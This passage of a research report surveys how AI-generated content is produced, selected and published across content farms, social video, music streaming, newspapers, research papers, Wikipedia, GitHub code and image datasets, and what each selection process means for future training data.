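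Ahrefs' figures suggest that companies use the savings from AI to publish more. AI users and non-users spent almost the same on content each month, about $2,475 and $2,442, but the median AI user published 17 articles, compared with 12 for the median non-user.

### AI-written news sites

Some publishers make their sites look like news outlets. NewsGuard, a company that tracks unreliable news sources, counts these sites in 16 languages. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* (Sadeghi, Dimitriadis et al.) reported a total of 3,006 in March 2026. *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reported that the total had reached 3,749 by July.

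NewsGuard's list covers sites that publish a substantial amount of AI content without significant human oversight, look like ordinary news sites, and don't clearly disclose their use of AI. Many of these sites earn money from automated advertising systems, which place brands' ads regardless of a site's quality. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells lists of such sites, and it has also launched a service with Pangram that detects them in real time (NewsGuard, 2026).

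Jordaan's article is about Jean-Marc Manach, a French journalist who has found 15,000 AI-written news sites in French alone. He looks for journalists who don't exist, implausible numbers of articles per day, and advertising IDs that appear on many sites, and doesn't use AI detectors. NewsGuard covers more languages but counts far fewer sites, perhaps because it requires strong evidence that nobody supervises the content.

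According to Manach, SEO professionals launched most of the sites, and fewer than 300 operators launched over three-quarters of them, an average of at least 37 sites each. *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms* (Waugh, 2025) describes two ways the sites make money: selling links, and earning advertising revenue from visitors sent by Google Discover, a personalised feed of recommended articles.

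Manach says that some sites earn hundreds or thousands of dollars a day from Discover, and that two operators made more than $2 million in three months from a single English-language site. These are one journalist's figures, and Jordaan doesn't explain how Manach obtained them.

### What search engines penalise

Google allows AI-generated text but not mass production aimed at search rankings. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) introduced a policy against "scaled content abuse", or generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings rather than help users. The policy applies whether people or software wrote the pages. Google also advises site owners that AI can be useful for researching a topic and adding structure to original content.

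Google's current spam policies list using generative AI to make many pages "without adding value for users" as an example of abuse. They also prohibit selling links to improve another site's ranking, and filling expired domains with low-value pages to exploit the domains' old reputations. Google may lower the ranking of sites that break the rules or remove them from its results, either automatically or after a human review. The pages stay online unless the owner takes them down, so a penalty doesn't necessarily keep them out of training data.

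There is little independent evidence on how well the policy works. Google's *New ways we’re tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024) reported 45% less low-quality, unoriginal content in search results after the changes, but Google was assessing its own product. Practical Ecommerce's *Google Spam Policies, Explained* describes widespread manual penalties for sites with too much AI-generated and low-grade text.

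In Ahrefs' survey, 4% of AI users and 3% of non-users reported a manual penalty in the previous year, but with only 111 non-users surveyed, that difference is too small to mean anything. Ahrefs also estimated that search traffic to respondents' sites grew by a median of 29% over a year for AI users and 24% for non-users. This gives no sign of a general penalty for using AI, though it doesn't show that AI caused the extra growth.

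Search engines may not penalize a site until it has grown large. Something Inc., a marketing firm, recounts a case study by the SEO consultant Glenn Gabe about the website National Today. Its local news section, which Gabe judged to be entirely AI-generated, grew to more than 850,000 pages in the search index before it collapsed. A publisher that spends almost nothing on its pages can profit from such a site even if it expects the site to lose its ranking eventually.

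Google has also recommended such sites. Manach says that in the summer of 2025, more than a year after the policy took effect, almost 20% of the 1,000 news sites that Google Discover recommended most were AI-generated.

Between February and August 2025, He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing. At least one AI-dominated site appeared in the top 10 results for 43.8% of searches, and in the top 20 for 63.5%. The median rank was 12 for AI-dominated sites and 11 for others, so Bing did not seem to push AI-dominated sites down much within the top 20. The study can't show whether Bing kept other AI-dominated sites out of the top 20.

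### What these publishers select for

Search-driven publishers choose topics mainly by what people search for. They have reason to publish a page for every phrase that might bring in a visitor or a customer, even if thousands of similar pages exist. They publish little on subjects with no search traffic and nothing to sell. When producing text is nearly free, volume matters more than the quality of any one page, and choosing the best of ten drafts is rarely worth the time.

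A page's tone depends on how it makes money. An affiliate site earns a commission only if the visitor buys, so its owner has a reason to prefer a confident recommendation over a statement that the evidence is mixed. Service businesses have a similar reason to sound confident. This is an inference from incentives, since no study has compared the drafts these publishers keep with the ones they discard.

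AutoBait's prompts are more direct evidence, at least for one network. In them, the operators tell the model to put the most shocking points first, to "inject real emotion (fear, anger, shock, relief)" into each slide, and to give readers something they haven't heard before. The operators selected for these traits in the prompt, so they didn't need to compare drafts. The effect on training data could be much the same as if they had, because the published articles don't normally include the prompt. A future model trained on them would learn that articles about moles and rashes are alarming, but not that a prompt made them so.

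AutoBait's prompt for trivia quizzes instructs the model to be accurate, perhaps because players would notice a wrong answer, but there is no such instruction in the prompt for its articles, which give examples such as "a sore that won't heal".

Publishers have a reason to care about accuracy when mistakes hurt them. A clinic that publishes the wrong opening hours will hear from its patients, and a shop that misdescribes a mug may have to refund the buyer. In Ahrefs' survey, 62% of AI users named spreading misinformation as one of the biggest risks of AI content, more than named any other risk. A site that depends on one-off visits, however, has usually earned its ad revenue by the time a reader spots a mistake. Google's definition of scaled content abuse concerns manipulation, originality and value to users, and doesn't mention factual errors.

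Errors can even increase a publisher's income. Manach says that readers of the site that earned $2 million spent a long time on deceptive articles because they were scrutinising them and writing complaints to the editors. Google's algorithm, he says, counted the extra time as a sign that readers liked the articles, so Discover kept recommending them.

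## Creators paid for views, listens and clicks

Social media platforms pay publishers directly for attention. A website owner has to attract visitors through search or links, but a creator (someone who posts videos, images or music for an audience) can upload a clip and let the platform find viewers. The platform's recommendation algorithm determines what each user sees next, so creators study it much as website owners study search rankings.

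### How platforms pay

Google, which owns YouTube, shares advertising income with channels according to how many people watch their videos and see the ads (NPR, *‘AI slop’ videos may be annoying, but they’re racking up views*, 2025). Facebook has paid "performance bonuses" for posts that draw a strong response. TikTok has had a programme that pays for longer, "high-quality" videos, although creators told 404 Media, a technology news site, that low-effort content can easily qualify.

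Music services usually set aside part of their income from subscriptions and ads and divide it among rights holders roughly in proportion to how often people play their tracks. Every extra play for one rights holder therefore takes a little money from the others.

Views can be worth several times more in one country than in another, because advertisers pay more to reach richer audiences. Weedon and colleagues report YouTube advertising rates of about $1 per 1,000 views in Pakistan, €4 to €5 in France and $5 to $7 in the United States. YouTube takes its share out of these amounts.

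The money is also worth more to creators where wages are low. Mark Lawrence I Garilao, a 21-year-old computer science student in the Philippines, makes AI videos about a kitten and its exasperated father. He told NPR that he earned $9,000 in his best month, more than a year's pay in the entry-level jobs he expects to find after graduating. The same income would give an American much less reason to give up other work.

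Platforms do not pay creators in dozens of countries. According to Weedon and colleagues, creators in those countries advise each other to open accounts through a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in Europe or North America.

### Who the creators are

The most detailed evidence comes from China, where Jiaru Tang and three colleagues carried out an ethnography between 2023 and 2025, published in *AI & Society*. They studied AI video producers, who usually hide their identities and working arrangements. ADM+S Centre's *Behind “AI slop”* (2026), a summary from the team's Australian research centre, reports that a typical creator could produce more than 50 videos a week and that some said they earned between 2,700 and 7,000 Australian dollars a month. The summary doesn't give a sample size or an average income, so these earnings may not be typical.

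Many of the producers run several accounts. In an earlier article, Tang and Wikström describe Xiaonan, a Chinese entrepreneur who started making AI videos after an internet company laid him off. He ran six TikTok accounts with over 100,000 followers each, and sold lessons with two partners. He said his students were often housewives, unemployed people and college students. Other creators told the researchers they also drove for Uber or sold goods on the street.

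Some creators manage dozens of accounts, each aimed at viewers in a different country. They may take a popular video from Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, add AI narration in French, Portuguese or Indonesian, and post it on TikTok. Tang and Wikström found that many of these videos drew hundreds of thousands of views despite clumsy dubbing and subtitles full of errors.

404 Media's *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* reports that Facebook was also paying people in India, Vietnam and the Philippines for strange AI images, which they had learned to make from YouTube videos and guides sold on Telegram. In one lesson, the Indian instructor Gyan Abhishek shows an image of a starving man covered in insects and says in Hindi that it must have earned $100 from 700 likes, though at the rate he quotes, $100 per 1,000 likes, it would have earned $70. He also recommends a page of fantastical houses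 because most of its traffic comes from abroad, mainly the United States.

American politics is another popular subject. When the social network X began to show accounts' locations, many that posed as American turned out to be based elsewhere. 404 Media's *America's Polarization Has Become the World's Side Hustle* lists "MAGA Nadine" in Morocco and "Native American Soul" in Bangladesh, and attributes such accounts to the platforms' payment schemes. X's labels are imperfect evidence because a VPN can hide a user's location. Even an accurate location doesn't show whether an account's owner wants money or wants political influence, as a state propagandist would.

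Weedon and colleagues describe a political video whose maker seems to have cared only about money. In December 2025, a 17-year-old in Burkina Faso used OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 to fake a news report about a coup in France. The video drew over 12 million views on Facebook and a complaint from President Macron, but earned the teenager only about €7. He then advertised lessons in making AI videos for about €10 an hour.

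| Creator | Reported income | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Garilao, Philippines | $9,000 in his best month | His interview with NPR |
| Xiaonan, China | Over $5,500 in one month from TikTok | His own live-streamed lesson |
| Some producers in China | A$2,700–7,000 a month | Their statements to researchers |
| Teenager, Burkina Faso | About €7 from his most famous video | News reports cited by Weedon and colleagues |

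These accounts show that people in several lower-income countries do this work, and that some are students, parents at home or people who have lost their jobs. No study has measured what share of creators live in each country, or their usual age, sex or income. Tang and Wikström's view that many come from India, Vietnam and China rests on their own observations. Xiaonan also sold lessons, and reporting a high income would help sell them.

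### Kapwing's estimates for YouTube

Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing software with AI tools, looked through the 100 top trending YouTube channels in every country in October 2025 for its *AI Slop Report*. It found that 278 of the 15,000 channels posted only AI slop. Those channels had 63 billion views and an estimated income of $117 million a year, according to *More than 20% of videos shown to new YouTube users*, a news report on the study.

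The 278 channels are fewer than 2% of those Kapwing checked, and all of them were already successful. The average of about $420,000 per channel therefore doesn't measure what the many channels that never reached a trending list earn. Kapwing also sorted channels by hand, and people could disagree about which ones fit its definition of slop as "careless, low-quality" content.

The income figures are less reliable than the view counts. Kapwing took them from Social Blade, a statistics site that multiplies a channel's views by a range of typical advertising rates, and used the midpoint of each range. This gave $4.25 million a year, or about $2 per 1,000 views, for the most-watched channel, India's *Bandar Apna Dost*, which shows a realistic monkey in human situations. The estimate for a South Korean channel about pets defeating wild animals also comes to about $2 per 1,000 views, although advertising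 rates differ greatly between countries.

Garilao's income suggests that $2 per thousand views may be much too high for some channels. At that rate, his nearly 500 million views would be worth about $1 million, but even two years at his best monthly income would come to only $216,000. Although he is one creator reporting his own earnings, the gap is large enough to treat Kapwing's $117 million estimate as a rough guess. Kapwing also didn't check whether each channel received advertising money.

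The company also opened a new YouTube account and scrolled through 500 Shorts, YouTube's brief vertical videos. It classed 104 of them, or 21%, as AI-generated. The test covered only what one new account saw in one format, though the Daily Dot's *Make it stop* reported the result as 20% of YouTube videos. Established users get recommendations based on what they have watched, so their feeds could contain far more AI video or far less.

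Kapwing ran a similar test on TikTok in 2026 and classed 59% of the 10,742 videos shown to new accounts as AI slop (Constantin, 2026, *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*). A new account's feed depends on both what people upload and what the platform promotes, and neither test can separate the two.

### Music that few people play

Some plays on music services may come from automated accounts. Suppose a service pays $3 for every 1,000 plays. A fraudster who used such accounts to play one song 10 million times would earn $30,000, but the song would attract attention. If the fraudster spread those plays across 10,000 AI-generated songs, each would get only 1,000 plays and none would look unusual, but the total earnings would be the same.

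The French streaming service Deezer reported receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in October 2026 (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). On peak days, they made up more than half of all new tracks. Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply* gives a figure of 30,000 a day for September 2025, so the number had nearly tripled in about a year.

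Yet these tracks account for only 1% to 3% of plays on Deezer, and the company found that up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent in 2025. If both figures held at the same time, genuine plays of AI tracks would make up 0.15% to 0.45% of all plays, or more if the fraud rate was below the 85% maximum.

Deezer's own policies also keep plays of AI tracks low, because it leaves these tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. Its detector recognises music from the most widely used generators but can miss music from others. Deezer sells the detector to other companies, so it has a financial interest in the problem.

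Sound quality doesn't seem to be why listeners avoid AI music. In a survey that the polling firm Ipsos ran for Deezer, 97% of 9,000 people couldn't tell AI songs from a human one in a blind test. A few AI songs have also found buyers. Weedon and colleagues mention Eddie Dalton, an AI-created singer whose songs topped the iTunes charts in April 2026.

Manuel Moussallam, Deezer's head of research, told Michigan Public (2025) that much of the music in the uploads was essentially spam. His team had wondered whether the uploads were a new genre or reflected a change in young people's taste, but found neither.

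Someone who uses software to fake plays of their songs has no reason to choose the best ones. They only need songs that the streaming service will accept, so most of their tracks are close to a random sample of what the generator produces for their prompts. A music model trained on every song uploaded to Deezer would learn from all of these tracks, even those nobody had listened to.

### Post, measure, copy

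Where viewers are real, creators can let them do the choosing. Tang and colleagues found that producers in China study clips that have already gone viral, work out a formula, test it, and only then produce it in bulk. In practice, the process might go like this:

1. A creator notices that videos of dancing pets are popular and writes a prompt for a cat on a motorcycle.
2. The creator generates 20 versions with different animals, settings and music, and posts them from several accounts.
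3. Within hours, the platform reports how many people watched each clip, how long they stayed and whether they shared it.
4. The creator drops the 19 weaker versions and makes dozens of clips like the most popular one.
5. Other creators notice the hit and copy it, and the first creator may sell them the prompt.

The Burkinabè teenager went through a similar process more slowly. He tried motivational videos without success, then made videos of a man turning into a snake, whales falling from the sky and lions attacking people in Paris. A clip of a futuristic haircutting machine earned him about €10. In December 2025 he moved on to fake news, starting with a video about a coup in Benin, and then used the same format for France.

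AI makes this kind of testing practical and, as with the shop owner's mug descriptions, more attempts mean a better chance of a hit. Garilao spends an hour or two on each clip and makes one or two a day, far fewer than a producer who posts 50 a week. He still follows trends, and attributes his best month to adding popular "Italian brainrot" characters, such as a shark in Nike trainers.

The shop owner discarded nine drafts, but a video creator usually publishes the failures too, and they may stay online. A clip's success affects future training data mainly by changing what the creator makes next. If one clip in a batch of 100 succeeds and the creator makes 100 more like it, that kind of clip goes from 1% of the creator's output to about half.

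Creators also copy each other, which spreads the effect well beyond one account. Tang and Wikström found hundreds of TikTok videos of animals doing the same "motorbike dance", all made with one AI template. Many had tens of millions of views, and some accounts posted dozens a day. Because these creators all get feedback from the same few recommendation algorithms, they are likely to converge on similar formats even without copying each other.

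### How payment rules affect the process

YouTube has long refused to pay for "repetitive" content. In July 2025 it changed the word to "inauthentic" and said this covered mass-produced videos. Casey Fiesler, who studies technology policy at the University of Colorado, told NPR that nothing in the change was explicitly about AI.

A year later YouTube was more specific, saying that a channel can lose its advertising income if it uploads many videos of any of three kinds: repetitive, low-quality videos, emotionally manipulative ones, and ones in which AI characters discuss sensitive topics. TechNews' *YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」* (2026), a Taiwanese report, describes this as a tightening of the rules. According to Southern's *YouTube Explains What Can Stop A Channel Getting Paid* (2026), YouTube called it a clarification of existing rules.

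In December 2026, YouTube also excluded fully AI-generated music from its payouts from subscription income. Music that people made partly with AI may still qualify, and the change doesn't settle whether AI tracks can earn money in other ways, according to EconoTimes' *YouTube Tightens Subscription-Payout Rules for Fully AI-Generated Music*.

These rules mostly target the fourth step, mass-producing the winner. Creators can respond by varying the clips more or spreading them over more accounts, which would hide the repetition without ending it. The rule on emotional manipulation goes further, because it penalises one of the traits that testing tends to favour. Nobody has yet published a measurement of how strictly YouTube enforces it. Videos that earn nothing also stay on the site unless they break some other rule, and YouTube still offers creators its own AI tools.

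Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has done less to discourage AI content. It told NPR that it allows AI content that meets its general standards, and it declined to remove the fake coup video. It has also launched Vibes, a feed of only AI-generated videos. Creators on Meta's platforms therefore have little reason to stop copying successful posts, as long as the copies don't break other rules.

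Creators seem to react when a rule threatens their income. On 17 August 2026, the Chinese fiction platform Fanqie began requiring AI comic dramas to have formal permission to use the original work. So many AI creators stopped posting that month that it became a trending topic, according to *谁在捧红AI超创* (2026), an article by 网易科技, the technology desk of the Chinese company NetEase.

The Chinese government has since gone much further. In December 2026 its broadcasting regulator announced the removal of nearly 500,000 microdramas, which are soap operas told in very short vertical episodes. The regulator judged about 280,000 of them formulaic and 195,000 vulgar. *China Declares War on AI Slop, Deletes a Year’s Worth of Microdramas* (Landymore, 2026) reports that more than 90% of the 430,000 microdramas released in the first eight months of the year were AI-generated. The regulator also told platforms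 to stop paying people to watch, a practice that makes view counts a poor guide to what people like even when every viewer is human.

### What Sora's closure suggests about demand

OpenAI's Sora app tested whether people would choose a feed made only of AI video. Its user count peaked at about a million and then fell below 500,000, and OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close the app. Weedon and colleagues conclude that AI videos seem to do well when platforms mix them with human-made ones, but struggle as a standalone product.

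Weak demand was only one of OpenAI's reasons for closing Sora. The app cost about $1 million a day to run, or roughly $2 per user. At American advertising rates of $5 to $7 per 1,000 views, each user would have needed to watch around 300 videos with ads every day to cover that. OpenAI was also short of computing power and facing more competition from Anthropic and Google, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). It moved its resources to coding and business products. The Decoder also cites copyright problems and worries about the company's image.

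The Burkinabè teenager could make videos that earned only a few euros partly because AI companies offered video generation cheaply to attract users. If prices rise to cover the cost of computing, creators will be able to afford fewer failed attempts, and the cheapest kinds of mass production may stop being profitable.

People also watch things they wouldn't pay for. *The Economy Has Spoken* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that AI-made items are flooding CGTrader, a marketplace for 3D models, but hardly anyone is buying them. In a free feed, someone can watch a strange clip for five seconds and the platform can still count it as a view. *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede et al., 2026) argues that AI slop meets a real demand because people collectively want more content than humans can make. That may be true of brief entertainment in a free feed but not of things people have to pay for or seek out.

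### What payment by the view selects for

Payment by the view favours clips that produce a reaction almost immediately. *Fact check* (Thoms, Ashraf and Dubnov, 2025) reports that many AI videos last only eight to ten seconds and depend on emotional triggers. Viewers react to starving children, animals in danger and fake political crises without any introduction. *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, a 2026 study of how the public talks about slop, adds that people find rapid scene changes and bright colours hard to ignore. François, a co-author of the report by Weedon and colleagues, says that slop captures more attention than it can hold. Creators can still profit if the algorithm promotes a clip based on its first few seconds.

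Creators also look for novelty, but within formats they can repeat. Abhishek tells his students that people respond more to more unusual images, such as a house shaped like a mushroom. Once that succeeds, the easiest next step is a house shaped like a rooster. *Bandar Apna Dost* has more than 500 videos, many of them variations on the same situations. A model trained on this material would learn from many odd subjects but few plots, camera angles and visual styles.

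Accuracy matters little in this process and can even reduce views. For example, a true report that nothing had happened in Paris would not have reached 12 million views.

Most of this material should influence image, video and audio models more than text models. Much of it has few words, and a large part is behind logins or in apps that Common Crawl's software doesn't reach. But companies that own platforms have their own copies. Google, which develops the video generator Veo, and Meta, which also builds AI video tools, could train on uploads without crawling anything. They would also have the view counts, which reflect both what the algorithm promoted and what users chose to watch.

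## Writers, programmers and hobbyists not paid by the view

Many people who publish AI output don't earn more when more people view it. A reporter wants to finish an article before the deadline, a scientist wants colleagues to take a paper seriously, a volunteer programmer wants software that works, and a hobbyist may just like a picture. Unlike the owner of an advertising-funded site, they often put their name to the work or need someone else to accept it, so they have reasons to reject bad output, though how well they do so varies a lot.

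### Newspapers

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Pangram detector flagged 9.1% of 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Just over half of those flagged appeared to be wholly AI-generated, and the rest mixed human and AI writing.

Some of the authors work for Pangram's developer, so they have an interest in the detector looking reliable. Pangram did pass one simple check, flagging only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022.

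AI text was most common in small local papers. The detector flagged 9.3% of articles in papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% in larger ones. The rate was above 15% at the chains Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, but below 1% at Hearst. Weather articles had the most AI text, while reports on war and crime had little. At Advance Publications, the detector flagged 81% of weather articles. An Advance company is suing the AI developer Cohere for training models on its journalism.

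The detector flagged 31% of articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish, for AI use, compared with 8% of English articles. Machine translation probably doesn't explain the gap, because translating a sample of English articles made the detector less likely to flag them.

At the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, AI text appeared mainly in the opinion pages. In the summer of 2025, Pangram flagged 4.6% of their opinion pieces and 0.7% of their other articles. Most of the flagged authors were occasional contributors, such as politicians, executives and scientists. The rate for regular columnists was below 0.5%. A guest contributor wants to publish an argument and usually has no newsroom to help with the writing.

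An editor's approval does not guarantee that an article is accurate. Russell and colleagues examined 100 articles that Pangram labelled AI-generated and 100 that it labelled human. They found that 41% of the AI-labelled articles and 5% of the human-labelled ones contained at least one false or unsupported claim of the kind language models invent. Typical errors were fabricated quotes, incorrect statistics and wrong dates. Small newsrooms may account for part of the gap, since those without enough staff to write their own articles may also lack the staff to check them.

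This doesn't contradict Dolezal and colleagues' result on accuracy, because they compared whole months of new websites and not individual articles.

In a sample of 200 newspaper articles flagged for AI use, each from a different paper, only seven disclosed it. Of those papers, 186 had no public policy on AI use, 12 allowed it and two banned it. The papers' own labels would therefore barely help a developer keep AI-written news out of a pretraining corpus.

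### Research papers

arXiv is a website where scientists post papers that journals may not have reviewed yet. In October 2025, its computer science section stopped accepting unpublished position papers and review papers, which summarise other people's research. arXiv's managers blamed AI for the large number of review papers it was receiving.

Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tested that explanation on titles and abstracts. They used Pangram and a second method, which estimates the share of AI text in a group of papers from the papers' adjectives. The second method had wrongly put the AI share of pre-ChatGPT reviews at 13.1%, so they corrected its later results with the Rogan–Gladen formula.

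| Computer science papers, 2025 | Reviews | Other papers |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 43.3% | 23.3% |
| Adjective method, corrected | 28.2% | 18.9% |

Both methods support the claim that reviews contain proportionally more AI text. However, scientists write far more research papers than reviews. Elazar and Antoniak estimate that AI-written research papers outnumber AI-written reviews almost six to one, so the new rule does not cover most AI-written papers.

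AI text also increased in physics, mathematics and statistics. Within computer science, its estimated share over the whole period was highest in Computers and Society, at 20.2%, and lowest in robotics, at 6.7%. Areas with more review papers tended to have more AI text, probably because a language model can draft a summary of existing work, while a robotics paper usually needs an experiment with a robot. Many scientists only want help with their English, so an AI-written abstract doesn't mean that AI did the research.

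For *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) asked colleagues and students which prompts they used to improve their writing. Typical answers were "Please polish the following text" and "Refine grammar, tone, and readability". They had GPT-3.5 apply such prompts to 3,000 paragraphs from papers written before ChatGPT. Twenty experts compared some of the originals with the polished versions and overall found the polished ones easier to understand and more exciting.

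Scientists therefore have a good reason to keep the AI version, even though its vocabulary is less varied. Miletić and Falk found that in more than 37,000 papers on language technology, "utilize" had become more common relative to "use", "comprehensive" relative to "good", and "subsequently" relative to "then". If many authors accept the same kind of edits, a future model will be trained on more of this formal style than scientists would produce unaided.

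People writing in a second language probably have the most to gain from such help. Neither study can confirm this, because both sort papers by subject and date rather than by the author's country or first language.

Some academic writing, such as peer review, can be a chore. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimates that language models wrote or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in peer reviews for four AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline and in reviews by people who reported less confidence in their judgement. These reviewers may have kept AI text because it let them finish the review, whether or not the text was good.

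### Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteers can change or delete each other's work, so more people can challenge an AI draft there than on most websites. On 20 March 2026, editors of the English edition banned using language models to generate or rewrite articles, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI generated articles* reports a vote of 40 to 2.

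Wikipedia's previous rule banned only new articles written from scratch by AI (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). Editors may still ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, provided it adds no content of its own, and may make limited use of it for translation. In February, the German edition had voted 208 to 108 for a broader ban that also covers discussion pages (The Decoder, *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content while other language editions take a softer approach*).

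Editors worry most about claims that nobody can verify. Wiki Education, whose programmes bring in about 19% of new active editors on English Wikipedia, ran 3,078 articles through the AI detector Pangram (*Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, 2026). Staff spent a month checking the 178 flagged articles by hand. More than two-thirds of them contained a plausible sentence citing a real, relevant-looking source that did not support it.

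An article about the beetle *Estola albosignata* had the same problem. According to 林承志 (2026) on the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, an AI-written passage cited real German and French publications, but the French one was about a different species. Someone who checks only that the cited publication exists will miss this kind of error.

Volunteers in a cleanup project founded in 2023 look for suspicious phrasing, then compare the text with its sources. They can use detectors to find candidates, but a high score alone isn't a valid reason for fast-track deletion. Wiki Education uses Pangram to decide which text needs a closer look and emails the editors concerned (*Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026)).

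How well this check works depends on who does it. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) cites research in which experienced editors could use their knowledge of Wikipedia's norms to judge AI drafts, while newcomers had to judge them before learning those norms.

IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) presents the ban as a way to protect a "purely human-written corpus". AI developers have long trained models on Wikipedia, so they benefit if the ban works. The ban can't keep out all AI text, because editors first have to notice it.

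### How much public code AI writes

Programmers share much of their code on GitHub, which records every change. A saved set of changes is called a commit. To propose changes to someone else's project, a programmer sends a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main version.

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a detector to distinguish AI-written from human-written functions (small, self-contained blocks of code) in the programming language Python. They started with functions that people had written in 2018. One language model described each function in English, and another wrote new code from the description. This produced pairs of human and AI code that did the same thing.

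By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of new Python functions by American programmers, compared with 24% in France, 23% in Germany, 20% in India, 15% in Russia and 12% in China, according to Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*. Less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%. Men and women used it equally. The Chinese figure may be misleading because many programmers there use a different site, Gitee.

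These figures predate most use of coding agents, which can complete whole programming tasks on their own. Agents often leave traces, such as a settings file or a line naming the agent as a co-author. In *Agentic Much?* (2026), Robbes, Matricon and colleagues searched 128,018 GitHub projects for these traces in February 2026 and estimated that 22% to 29% had used an agent.

The same team later estimated that 72% to 76% of GitHub projects created after August 2025 used coding agents (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*). This sample and the earlier one leave out very small and obscure projects.

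A project can use an agent once and still consist mostly of human code, so the share of changes is more informative. AI Focus' *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026) reports that about 5% of public GitHub commits in March 2026 carried a coding tool's mark. Amplifying (2026) found signs of an agent in 17.8% of a sample of the 1,990 most recent public pull requests as of 1 December. Because one figure covers commits and the other pull requests, they don't show a trend. Both are probably too low, because programmers can turn the marks off.

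### What tests and code review catch

Code differs from most writing because a computer can check part of it. A coding agent typically works in a loop:

1. The model reads the task and changes the code.
2. The agent runs the program's tests, which check that particular inputs give the right results.
3. If a test fails, the model receives the error message and tries again.
4. Once the tests pass, the agent saves the changes or sends a pull request.

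Suppose a model writes 100 changes, half of them correct, and the tests catch 80% of the faulty ones. Fifty correct changes and ten faulty ones pass. If the programmer publishes only these, correct code makes up 83% of what is published, compared with 50% of what the model wrote. That is a selection weight of about 1.7 for correct code and about 0.3 for faulty code. A model trained on the published code therefore learns from a smaller share of faulty changes than the earlier model wrote.

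Tests catch only the problems someone thought to test for. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers to judge 296 AI-written changes without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how strictly they judged human code. Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the problem or broke other parts of the program, while others worked but were badly written.

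The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025, and they could not revise their work after feedback. Newer models may do better, but code can still pass a test without satisfying a maintainer.

Human reviewers could catch what tests miss, but often no human reviews the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in fairly popular projects. GitHub showed no review for 61% of them, and only AI tools had reviewed another 23%. People took part in reviewing the remaining 16%, and more than a quarter of their comments were instructions to an AI tool. Some programmers may have read the code without leaving a comment.

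Human code often goes unreviewed too. In projects with pull requests from both people and agents, 35% of those from people and 29% of those from agents had no recorded review. The two groups differed more in who reviewed them. Among reviewed pull requests, people alone reviewed 25% of those from people and 8% of those from agents.

Acceptance rates are a poor measure of how strict reviewers are. In five projects that *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined, maintainers merged 41% of agents' attempts to make the software faster and 80% of people's. Among changes that someone other than the author had approved, the rates were 95% for agents and 96% for people. Much of the gap came from people merging their own code without approval. At the software company Airbyte, 136 of 145 unapproved changes were merged by the people who wrote them.

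Labeling code as AI-written also seems to affect whether maintainers accept it. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) compared pull requests within the same projects. Maintainers merged pull requests from openly identified agents 10.4 percentage points less often than those from humans, but the gap was 4.0 points when the agent's role was undisclosed. Maintainers may be stricter when they know an agent wrote the code, or programmers may disclose agents mainly for certain kinds of work.

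Many new software projects have few contributors, so there may be nobody else to review a change. Contributors can publish whatever seems to work, and anyone collecting public code to train models may copy it along with code that several experts have checked.

### Image hobbyists and JourneyDB

Image tools let users choose among several pictures. When someone types a prompt such as "butterfly going to the bathroom" into Midjourney, the program returns four small pictures, and the user can enlarge, or "upscale", a favourite.

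JourneyDB, a dataset of AI images, contains only pictures that users had enlarged. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) explains that the dataset's creators collected them from Midjourney's server on the chat platform Discord. Midjourney generates four pictures for each prompt, and the dataset omits the three that the user passed over, so a model trained on JourneyDB learns only from the pictures users chose.

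As with the shop owner's mug descriptions, choosing among just four pictures can have a large effect. If one picture in ten has a dramatic sunset, and users always enlarge a sunset when at least one of their four pictures has one, sunsets make up 34% of the dataset. Real users have different tastes, which weakens the effect, and some enlarge a picture only to look at it more closely.

The dataset records the preferences of people who used one image tool in one place. They aren't a representative sample of the public by age, sex or country, or even of people who share AI images. If Midjourney's users like fantasy art more than most people do, a model trained on their favourites will probably produce more of it than most people want.

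Personal taste also gives little protection against errors. A hobbyist who wants a beautiful picture of a butterfly may not notice or care that the wings have the wrong pattern, while a biologist choosing a textbook illustration would probably reject it.

### How these choices compare

| Publisher | What usually decides | What it favours | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
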